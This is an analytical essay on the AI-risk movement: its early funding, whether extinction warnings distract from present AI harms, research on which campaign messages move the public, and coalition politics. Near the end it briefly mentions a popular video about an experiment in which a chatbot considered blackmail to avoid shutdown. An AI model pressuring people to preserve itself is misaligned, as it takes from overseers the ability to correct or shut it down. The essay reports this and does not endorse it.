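Open Philanthropy set up a full programme on AI risk in 2016, under Karnofsky. That August it gave MIRI $500,000, despite reservations about MIRI's technical approach. It gave another $3.75 million in October 2017, after MIRI's well-received paper on logical induction, a method for reasoning under uncertainty. By July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Campos and Schiff put its grants to the whole field at $330 million by 2023, so MIRI's share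 was probably about 5 per cent. This pattern is consistent with the distinction Karnofsky drew in 2012 between the cause and the charity.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was about twice everything MIRI received. Some people in the field think the grant made AI more dangerous by helping OpenAI advance faster. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over safety. Many of the people who made AI risk respectable also had ties to the AI companies. Musk and Thiel both backed OpenAI at its founding. Dario Amodei, who had doubted the bomb analogy in the 2011 call, advised Open Philanthropy, led safety research at OpenAI and then started Anthropic.

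None of these backers seems to have joined because an AI-risk organisation ran a health or poverty programme. Humanitarian work did help AI safety indirectly, however. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, so Karnofsky's record of evaluating charities that mostly served the poor helped him gain influence over a fortune that later paid for AI safety. But GiveWell was a separate organisation that did this work for its own sake. The Singularity Institute could hardly have gained similar influence by reviewing the evidence on diet.

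### A technical problem for experts

Campos and Schiff think the early movement made a more basic choice when it treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people something to do, such as eating less meat, recycling at work or joining a protest. Someone who became worried about AI in 2010 but could not do advanced mathematics could do little except give money to people who could.

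Campos and Schiff think the AI-risk movement's early choices hurt it in several ways. AI risk remained a minor public issue until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the movement could not call on large numbers of people to march or write to politicians. Relying on a few rich donors also left it vulnerable if one failed, as Sam Bankman-Fried did when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Close friendships with people at AI companies may also have made some groups reluctant to fund anything that would anger those companies. Campos and Schiff borrow a comparison with environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives.

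Campos and Schiff's best example of someone AI campaigners could have learned from is Henry Spira, an animal-welfare campaigner with very little money. He ran advertisements and demonstrations against companies such as Revlon while talking regularly to their employees, and kept up the pressure until the companies made specific changes. Campos and Schiff also mention the radical flank effect, in which extreme activists make a company more willing to negotiate with moderate ones, but they acknowledge that researchers have also found it to backfire.

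Spira showed what a few people can do, but he had advantages that the Singularity Institute lacked. He could name a company, describe what it was doing to animals and demand that it stop. In 2005 no company was close to building the machine that the Institute feared, and DeepMind did not yet exist. To campaign as Spira did, the Institute would have had to work on AI harms that people could already see. That would have made it a different organisation, which its founders would probably have had little interest in running.

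Global emissions rose for decades after climate change became a popular cause, so the comparison with it is also weaker evidence for mass movements than it seems. The expert approach to AI has had some unusual successes. In 2023 the heads of most leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Campos and Schiff attribute this largely to the same close ties that worry them. They also compare the movement with the nuclear safety and open-source software communities, which experts led as well. These movements are too few, and their problems too different, to show how much the framing mattered.

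### Other explanations for the money

The simplest argument against the Institute's early choices is that large gifts arrived only after a new organisation, which had a plainer name and was led by a professor, asked for them. The sums below fit that account, except those in the second row.

| Organisation | Year | Money | Public image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 2009 | $631,794 received | Bloggers, the Summit, the old name |
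| Future of Humanity Institute | 2013 | About $1 million budget | Oxford philosophers |
| MIRI | 2014 | $1,237,557 revenue | New name, mathematical research |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $10 million from Musk | MIT professor, leading AI researchers |

The Future of Humanity Institute had nearly everything that critics wanted from the Singularity Institute. It was based at Oxford, published peer-reviewed papers and had a respectable name. Yet its 2013 budget was about the same as MIRI's in 2014, so respectability was evidently not enough to attract large sums before 2014. Sinick might have replied that the Singularity Institute's reputation also limited the Oxford institute's funding, but there is no direct evidence of that.

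Nick Bostrom, the Oxford institute's director, published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Musk recommended it publicly that August, about five months before his gift in January 2015, though he had expressed similar fears before it came out. Open Philanthropy called it the most detailed argument for this kind of risk. The book was partly a product of the Institute's early choices, since Bostrom had discussed these ideas with its staff on mailing lists for more than a decade and drew on many of theirs. The small technical readership may therefore have helped bring in the money indirectly, through a writer whom outsiders trusted more than the Institute.

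Progress in AI offers another explanation. Open Philanthropy's review cites substantial recent advances in machine learning and surveys in which many researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do most human jobs within ten years. A donor who thought the danger absurd in 2005 could have changed his mind by 2015 even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky. Because the book appeared during this period of rapid progress, nobody can separate the book's effect from that of the progress by the dates alone.

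The beliefs of a few individuals may matter more than an organisation's name or tone. Tallinn became a donor under the Institute's old name because its arguments convinced him, and he then helped to found the organisation that received Musk's $10 million. When so much depends on two or three rich people, total funding can rise tenfold because one of them reads a book or goes to a conference. General theories about names and tone are hard to test on so few decisions.

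The losses are even harder to count, because donors who stopped listening when they heard the word "singularity" did not write to the Institute to say so. No AI-risk group ran a humanitarian programme at the time, so the Institute's path cannot be compared with that alternative. Its proposed nutrition panel, the Persistent Problems Group, might have provided a test of it.

Karnofsky is the clearest case of a sceptic who later controlled large sums. More than four years passed between his review and Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI. If the Institute had won him over in 2012 and he had secured it $500,000 a year, it could have roughly doubled its 2011 budget. But he had written that he enjoyed Yudkowsky's work and valued the staff's preference for being right over being polite, so even with a gentler manner and a duller name, the Institute would still have had to answer him about tools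 and agents, and about the theft.

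## Does extinction talk draw attention from present harms?

Present AI harms could get too little attention for many reasons, but critics such as Crawford and Gebru blame talk of extinction. They think problems such as biased software would get more resources if people talked about extinction less. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this as a claim about talent, funding and attention. Attention can mean public concern, press coverage or legislators' time. Warnings of extinction could reduce one of these for present harms without affecting the others, so each needs its own evidence.

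The claim that extinction talk draws attention from present harms is easiest to defend if the total amount of attention is fixed. If a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI a month and 25 are about extinction, 75 are left for everything else. But interest in extinction may be part of why the newspaper prints so many stories about AI. If it would otherwise have printed only 75, the other subjects have lost nothing. Present harms could therefore receive a smaller share of coverage without having lost any to extinction. A rise in the number of stories about bias would not rule out distraction either, because the number might have risen faster without the talk of extinction.

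### What headlines do to readers

The best evidence is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all recruited through a site that pays people to take part in research.

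One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. In the February study, participants rated only capability, and the wording of the question confused it with likelihood. The later studies separated the two.

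The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on their concern about present harms.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
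| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjustment accounts for that number because a few of so many tests will look positive by luck.

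Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the critics, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The June study did not replicate it. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which makes a fall of more than 0.2 points unlikely. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

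People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This suggests that the public hasn't forgotten about bias and job losses. But it is only weak evidence against distraction, because some of these harms have already happened and people would probably rate them as more likely anyway.

The experiments have two larger limitations. First, they measured concern rather than salience, which is how highly people rank an issue's importance against other issues. Someone can rate both bias and extinction eight out of ten and still write to her representative about only one. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for some rankings and offered participants a petition to sign, but their published test of the distraction claim uses only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Second, the extinction headlines did not replace other stories, because the control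 group was given none. On a front page, a story about extinction may push out one about sentencing software.

Hoes put the finding modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, welcomed the paper and admitted he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out.

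A survey of individuals cannot show how a foundation divides its budget or how a committee allocates its hearings. A legislator may be just as worried about bias after a briefing on extinction but have time to work on only one of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The survey result and this argument could both be true, since the small group of people who set those agendas could change their priorities without any change in public opinion.

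### Press coverage and searches

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, thought the press was the one place where the two efforts might compete. She did not think the coverage helped longer-term safety, her own field. In her view, most articles about advanced AI were alarmist pieces in the style of the *Terminator* films, and some AI researchers dismissed the risk because they knew only this caricature. She would have been "very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence altogether" and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

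In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that AI was already causing harm and that constant attention to the end of the world had made things worse. He also complained that reporters rarely distinguished between what Coxon knew through his work and what he was guessing. Ball (2026) followed four days later with *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

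An interview like Coxon's probably pushes other AI stories aside for a few days, but it is harder to say whether the effect lasts. A good test would compare the number of stories about fraud, bias and job losses over the following months with the earlier trend. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still fairly small, and the studies it lists mostly identify themes and moods. One of them covered 30 years of the New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better health care. Both can grow when a newspaper writes more about AI, so the study does not show whether either would have grown faster without the other.

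In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rely on a 2023 check by Erich Grunewald, who looked for signs that present harms had lost attention. Grunewald worked on AI governance and was himself closer to the extinction-risk camp. He compared Google searches, a rough measure of what people are curious about, from before and after the spring of 2023, when the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction put extinction risk in the news.

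Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher afterwards. But ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, so Grunewald also built a statistical model that allowed for this. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. He could not distinguish most of the other effects from zero. He called this weak evidence because the model probably left out other influences on both kinds of search.

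He also found that several well-known critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster during the same period. However, some people may have followed them for their attacks on extinction warnings rather than out of interest in sentencing software.

### Companies and legislators

Readers can remain worried about bias while companies and politicians neglect it. Swoboda and colleagues examined this version of the claim. They took it from several sources, including a *Nature* editorial and a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and set it out as two premises and a conclusion. Here it is in slightly simpler words:

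1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy and argue for regulating themselves;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - politicians concentrate on possible future AI when they propose laws.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today.

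Conclusion: talk of existential risk from AI distracts from the real harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have prompted both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in policy debates about most industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down the risks. If AI executives played up the risks to avoid regulation, they were taking a chance, because frightened politicians may regulate more.

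Swoboda and colleagues give a weaker reply to the claim that companies steer discussion towards extinction. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that Google took the feature offline. But a company has to respond to a scandal about its own product, and may still prefer to talk about extinction at other times.

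For politicians, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was also part of Grunewald's check, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. These examples show that politicians who heard a lot about extinction still acted on present harms. They are now out of date, though. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that autumn Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk, followed two weeks later by one on chatbots that act as companions. California's legislators evidently had time for both subjects, though they might have passed a stronger law on chatbots if they had not also been working on catastrophic risk.

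The second premise assumes that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this is generally true but accept that some measures compete. For example, someone worried about bias may want companies to remove prejudice from a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider this useless. A legislature's time is also limited, but a hearing on extinction might replace one on farm subsidies rather than one on biased software.

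Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, so their experiments do not test any part of the first premise, which is about investors, executives, companies and politicians. They do directly test the conclusion for one kind of attention. Grunewald's evidence on policy is relevant to the claimed effect on politicians. For the other three effects, Swoboda and colleagues mostly offer examples and alternative explanations. Even refuting all the premises would leave the conclusion open, because extinction talk could distract people in a way the argument does not list, such as filling the agenda of an international meeting.

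There is some evidence that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms once, at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of the four discussions of risks there were about subjects related to extinction, and the other was about harm to society, including unfairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a global meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on local air pollution. This is a fair reason for the choice, but it still left less time for people who wanted to discuss discrimination.

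According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but they too were evidently able to put present harms first without stopping all talk of it.

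### Money

In 2018, Krakovna saw little competition for money between safety work on advanced AI and safety work on existing systems, because donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk were worried about advanced AI in particular and were unlikely to fund work that helped only with existing systems. She compared the two budgets to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

Grants made soon after the warnings of 2023 fit this account. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it granted the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Grunewald, who collected these figures, noted that foundations can take more than a few months to change their priorities.

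Later funding pledges are much larger. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, promised $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, a programme to give people more say in how AI develops, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The programme covers education and the arts as well as work, democracy and security, so only part of the money is likely to go to reducing present AI harms. In Europe, 18 funders have promised €10 million for public-interest work on AI, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

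Funding for AI safety has grown even faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million in 2025, about four times what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. Manifund expects Coefficient to give $1 billion in 2026, but warns that many of its figures are guesses. Elsewhere it describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general.

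A funding gap this wide counts as distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to present AI harms. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose other large cause is global health. If they had never heard of extinction risk, they would probably have funded more malaria nets rather than audits of sentencing software. Extinction risk may therefore take more money from general humanitarian work than from work on present AI harms.

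Investment linked to AI risk can also raise money for present causes such as malaria. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It is doing this because it wants to fund AI policy work without having a financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, although nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

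Krakovna's account is less accurate now, because some donors pay for both kinds of AI work. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, alongside Jaan Tallinn and several AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It has also given $450,000 for meetings where leading scientists discuss how to reduce AI risks. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2026 grant, $150,000 of that total, under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A civil-rights group might have hoped for money from that budget. The amount is tiny beside $500 million, but Krakovna did not see this kind of competition in 2018.

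The overlap is much larger at the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme on AI resilience covers biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026. If the programme has a fixed budget, spending more on model safety leaves less for its work on young people, regardless of how total funding changes elsewhere. By 1 November the foundation had not published its list of grants, so outsiders could not check how it had divided the money.

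### Researchers

Krakovna thought that extinction risk was not taking researchers away from present harms, because the field was still very small and attracted people with different motives. The first reason is out of date. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Based on the terms each paper used, they classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

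These figures don't show that extinction gets as much research as present harms. Roytburg and Miller used "safety" to include work on making systems reliable and secure, much of which would be useful even if nobody feared extinction. They also left out papers that had not appeared at a conference. But the ethics researchers were publishing as much as the safety researchers, which would be surprising if most of their potential recruits had gone into safety instead.

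Her point about motives has better support. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side, so few researchers seem to move between the two. But the sides are less separate than this suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, about half had used terms from both lists. The 83 per cent figure also depends on how Roytburg and Miller classified each author.

Co-authorship also can't show what students would otherwise have chosen. Two groups that never work together can still compete for the same graduates, university posts and places at conferences. It would help to ask safety researchers what they would be doing if they had never heard of extinction risk. If most say they would be building more capable models for an AI company, then extinction research has not drawn many people away from the study of bias.

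## Do campaigns on present harms help work on extinction risk?

Campaigns on present AI harms could help prevent extinction in two ways. A parent who protests about chatbots' effects on children may start to worry about more capable systems and support limits on them too. A campaign may also win a law that makes a catastrophe less likely, such as a requirement to test AI models before release, even if the campaign's supporters never think about extinction. Most of the research deals with the earlier question of what gets people to act on AI at all. It covers present AI harms but not general humanitarian work such as malaria nets.

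### Concern, salience and willingness to act

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) combines this survey with a later test of campaign messages. Two of its four authors work for Seismic, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Seismic wants to prevent a catastrophe, so it had no obvious reason to hope that warnings of extinction would do badly, but it does have a professional interest in concluding that more campaigns are needed.

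Their results show why it matters which question a pollster asks.

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Does this worry you? | About 60% worry about losing control of AI, 60% about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs |
| Salience | Which problems matter most? | AI comes below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |
| Willingness to act | Which message is most likely to make you act? | Jobs score highest and existential risk lowest |

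People are as concerned about losing control of AI as they are about losing jobs to it, but this does not mean that both issues would fill a town hall. Trippenbach and colleagues care more about salience, or how highly voters rank an issue, because a high ranking gives legislators a reason to resist lobbyists. If voters merely agree that an issue is worrying, the lobbyists usually win.

In an older survey, Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), respondents named, without prompting, the three things they thought most likely to wipe out humanity within 100 years. Only about 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons.

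### Two tests of what moves people

Seismic ran its message test in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. A simple way to score a message is

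(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

Jobs had the highest average, and the messages about children also did well, with little difference among the three. Existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's abstract puts it last in every demographic group, but in the results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

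The method makes even someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages call some of them the least compelling. A low score therefore shows that other messages appeal to people more, but not that talk of extinction puts them off. Respondents also only said what would move them, which is easier than writing to a member of Congress.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, although they concerned a future catastrophe rather than a present harm. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, and world events may have helped the weapons messages. Still, whether a danger was familiar seems to have mattered as much as whether it was present or future. Someone worried about extinction might do better to talk about engineered viruses than about inequality.

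Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. It isn't neutral about activism either. In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, it regretted that scattered protests over AI had not yet become a movement like the climate movement, and offered lessons from its research. The Lab preregistered the plan for its March 2026 trial, which randomised 3,467 British adults, had them read about AI harms, and then measured how willing they were to act.

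Environmental harm scored highest on the Lab's index of willingness to act, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The petition makes this better evidence than a survey of opinions, but the index is hard to convert into a number of people. A score of 14 against 100 does not mean that a seventh as many readers would act, and the overall petition figure combines readers of every topic. You would want the share of signatures for each topic to know what an organiser loses by leading with extinction.

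The two tests agree about extinction but not about jobs, which led in America but came well behind the environment in Britain. This may partly be because Seismic did not test the environment as a theme. Seismic's focus groups also suggest that worry about jobs may not lead to action, because people often thought it was up to them to retrain. Americans and Britons might also respond differently. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, asked for $52,750 to run message experiments in both countries, which would help to settle whether they do.

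### Why extinction might be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction may not persuade people. First, people avoid reminders of death, and terror management theory predicts that they will protect themselves by dismissing the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid progress sound unrealistic to them. Third, people respond more to information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

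All three come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. The first also fits their examples badly. They think campaigners can reach the public through stories of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Those stories are also reminders of death, yet Google searches for "AI regulation" rose when the press covered them in August 2025.

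They discuss another awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This is a good answer, but it relies on the third reason and suggests that the first explains little, since people can evidently respond to a story about mass death if they can picture it happening to them.

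### The case for a broad coalition

Some people who fear extinction from AI have concluded that they need allies who care about jobs, children and data centres. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the AI-policy news site Transformer, sets out the case. AI-safety groups had spent years talking to experts and officials in private, but this had produced little binding law. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, claimed to have raised $140 million. Campaigners could not match that sum, but they could seek support from voters.

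Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress was going to legislate on AI and that the organised groups that took part would shape the result. He wanted the people AI already hurts at the centre of the movement because he thought they would fight hardest. He also saw lost jobs and surveillance as "symptoms" of one problem, a small group of unaccountable executives and investors, and said people who feared extinction were worried about the same executives.

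John Sherman, who runs a charity that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wanted to start conversations with parents and people who live near data centres by talking about what already worried them.

This is a good argument about how to get people to listen, but it is less convincing about which policies would result. Voters who think the problem is that a few billionaires have too much power might be satisfied with a tax on AI profits or a public stake in the companies. Under either policy, the companies could keep building the same dangerous systems.

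Campaigners have also turned to social media to reach a wider public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced video makers on condition that 60 per cent of their output concerned AI's effects on society, which could include effects on jobs as well as catastrophe. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

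Some of the most successful videos are about AI killing people. Drew Spartz made one about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. These numbers seem to contradict the message tests, but views measure attention, whereas the two tests were meant to measure something closer to action. People watch many disaster stories without writing to a politician afterwards.

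Campaigners on present harms could also lose from an alliance with extinction-risk groups. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI & Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to rival AI camps had polarised the field. She thought policymakers now saw AI safety as a side to join or oppose, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. A group that has spent years working on biased software may not want to take on AI safety's opponents as well.

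### Leicht's case against a mass movement

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht (September 2025), argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. His main reason was that AI policy has to change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on computing power, would now be defending an obsolete demand. Experts can switch to a better demand within weeks, but supporters who marched for the old one may feel betrayed. He contrasted this with Brexit, where people with very different motives could all campaign for one unchanging goal.

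Campaigners for road safety can move from seat belts to speed limits and check whether deaths are falling. Leicht pointed out that nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. He expected that a movement without such a measure would drift towards related but more popular causes, such as inequality, the environment or dislike of technology companies.

Leicht's argument about drift is strongest against groups that want technical regulation. He said that the movement had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, but MIRI's goal of a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI is that ambitious. That demand is simple and will not need rewriting when training methods change, but it is much harder to win than a transparency rule.

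Leicht also worried about reputation. If AI-safety donors paid to create a movement, opponents could dismiss even spontaneous public support as "astroturf" (fake grassroots). One protester's bad behaviour could also damage every organisation that shared his cause. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction risk, and OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers". In contrast, Transformer argued that an organised movement gives angry people something lawful to do. It said that decades of climate activism had not led to the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

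Radical activists can help moderate ones or harm them, as Campos and Schiff noted. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave the example of Insulate Britain, an unpopular group that blocked major roads. The Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht thinks this works only when the public can tell the moderates from the radicals, and he doubts the public could do so if the same donors funded both.

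He would prefer a variety of small organisations, each representing a particular group of people on a particular issue. His example is Encode, a youth group that has made progress by backing laws against child sexual abuse material. Others could represent workers or artists. An AI-safety group could work with one of them on a single bill and then end the partnership. A scandal in one group would also do less damage to the rest.

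### Alliances that depend on vague words

In a 2023 essay, *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that depends on its members not noticing that they mean different things by the same word. He had interviewed people about what they meant by "consciousness" and got many different answers. Most used the word for whatever inner experience they valued, so they could all agree that consciousness mattered morally without noticing that they disagreed about what it was.

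The demand to slow down AI can also unite people who disagree about other things. In February 2026, PauseAI, which wants a pause in developing the most advanced systems, marched through London with a new group called Pull the Plug. About 300 people attended at the peak, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, whereas a PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. PauseAI's chief executive told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

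The marchers wanted to slow different things. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while many marchers worried about the water that data centres use. Some illustrators objected that AI companies had taken their work, and a musician proposed licences for legitimate uses of AI. Pull the Plug wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a participant's account of the day, dwells on the companies' defence contracts and their ties to authoritarian governments.

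Each member of the alliance might accept a settlement that does nothing for the others. If AI companies paid illustrators for their pictures, the illustrators might stop campaigning while AI development continued just as fast. Better data-centre cooling might save water without making AI any safer. An alliance that looks strong could therefore weaken once a government offered to meet one of its demands.

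The march obscured disagreements less than it might have, because the speakers admitted their differences. Allies who know they disagree can still back a precise measure for separate reasons, as Stix and Maas recommended. PauseAI's American branch takes roughly this approach, welcoming people with any worry about AI if they support its proposed solutions.

The more drastic a group's demands, the less it gains from allies who misunderstand its warning about extinction. People can vote for independent testing for many different reasons, but Duleba argued that a worldwide halt needs supporters who accept the full warning.

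The Philadelphia Inquirer reports on a declaration of AI priorities that labour unions, a conservative think tank and public figures from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon have endorsed. One of the declaration's headings is "Keeping Humans In Charge". A union could reasonably take that to mean that a person should decide whom to hire and fire, while the Future of Life Institute, which promotes the declaration, also worries about machines that nobody can switch off. The phrase can cover both concerns, but legislators would have to specify in a bill which systems it applied to.

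### The alliance over state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The alliance against it eventually included AI-safety groups, child-safety groups, unions and populists of both parties. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove the moratorium.

The vote left the states free to act, although it did not itself require any company to prevent a catastrophe. That autumn California passed a law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots. The alliance therefore helped protect a measure against catastrophe, even though many of its members had joined for other reasons. It is less clear how much the AI-safety groups contributed. Leicht gave much of the credit to Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thought senators voted as they did because they believed the opposition was genuine.

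A year later, the same alliance had to respond to the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages published by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft would have applied the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI to the whole country, made them easier to enforce and given more money to the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

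The draft might have tempted someone who cared only about extinction, but the main AI-safety groups rejected it forcefully. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements left out what the draft would do for safety and linked overriding state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. He argued that the groups had committed themselves to partners who would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on advanced AI.

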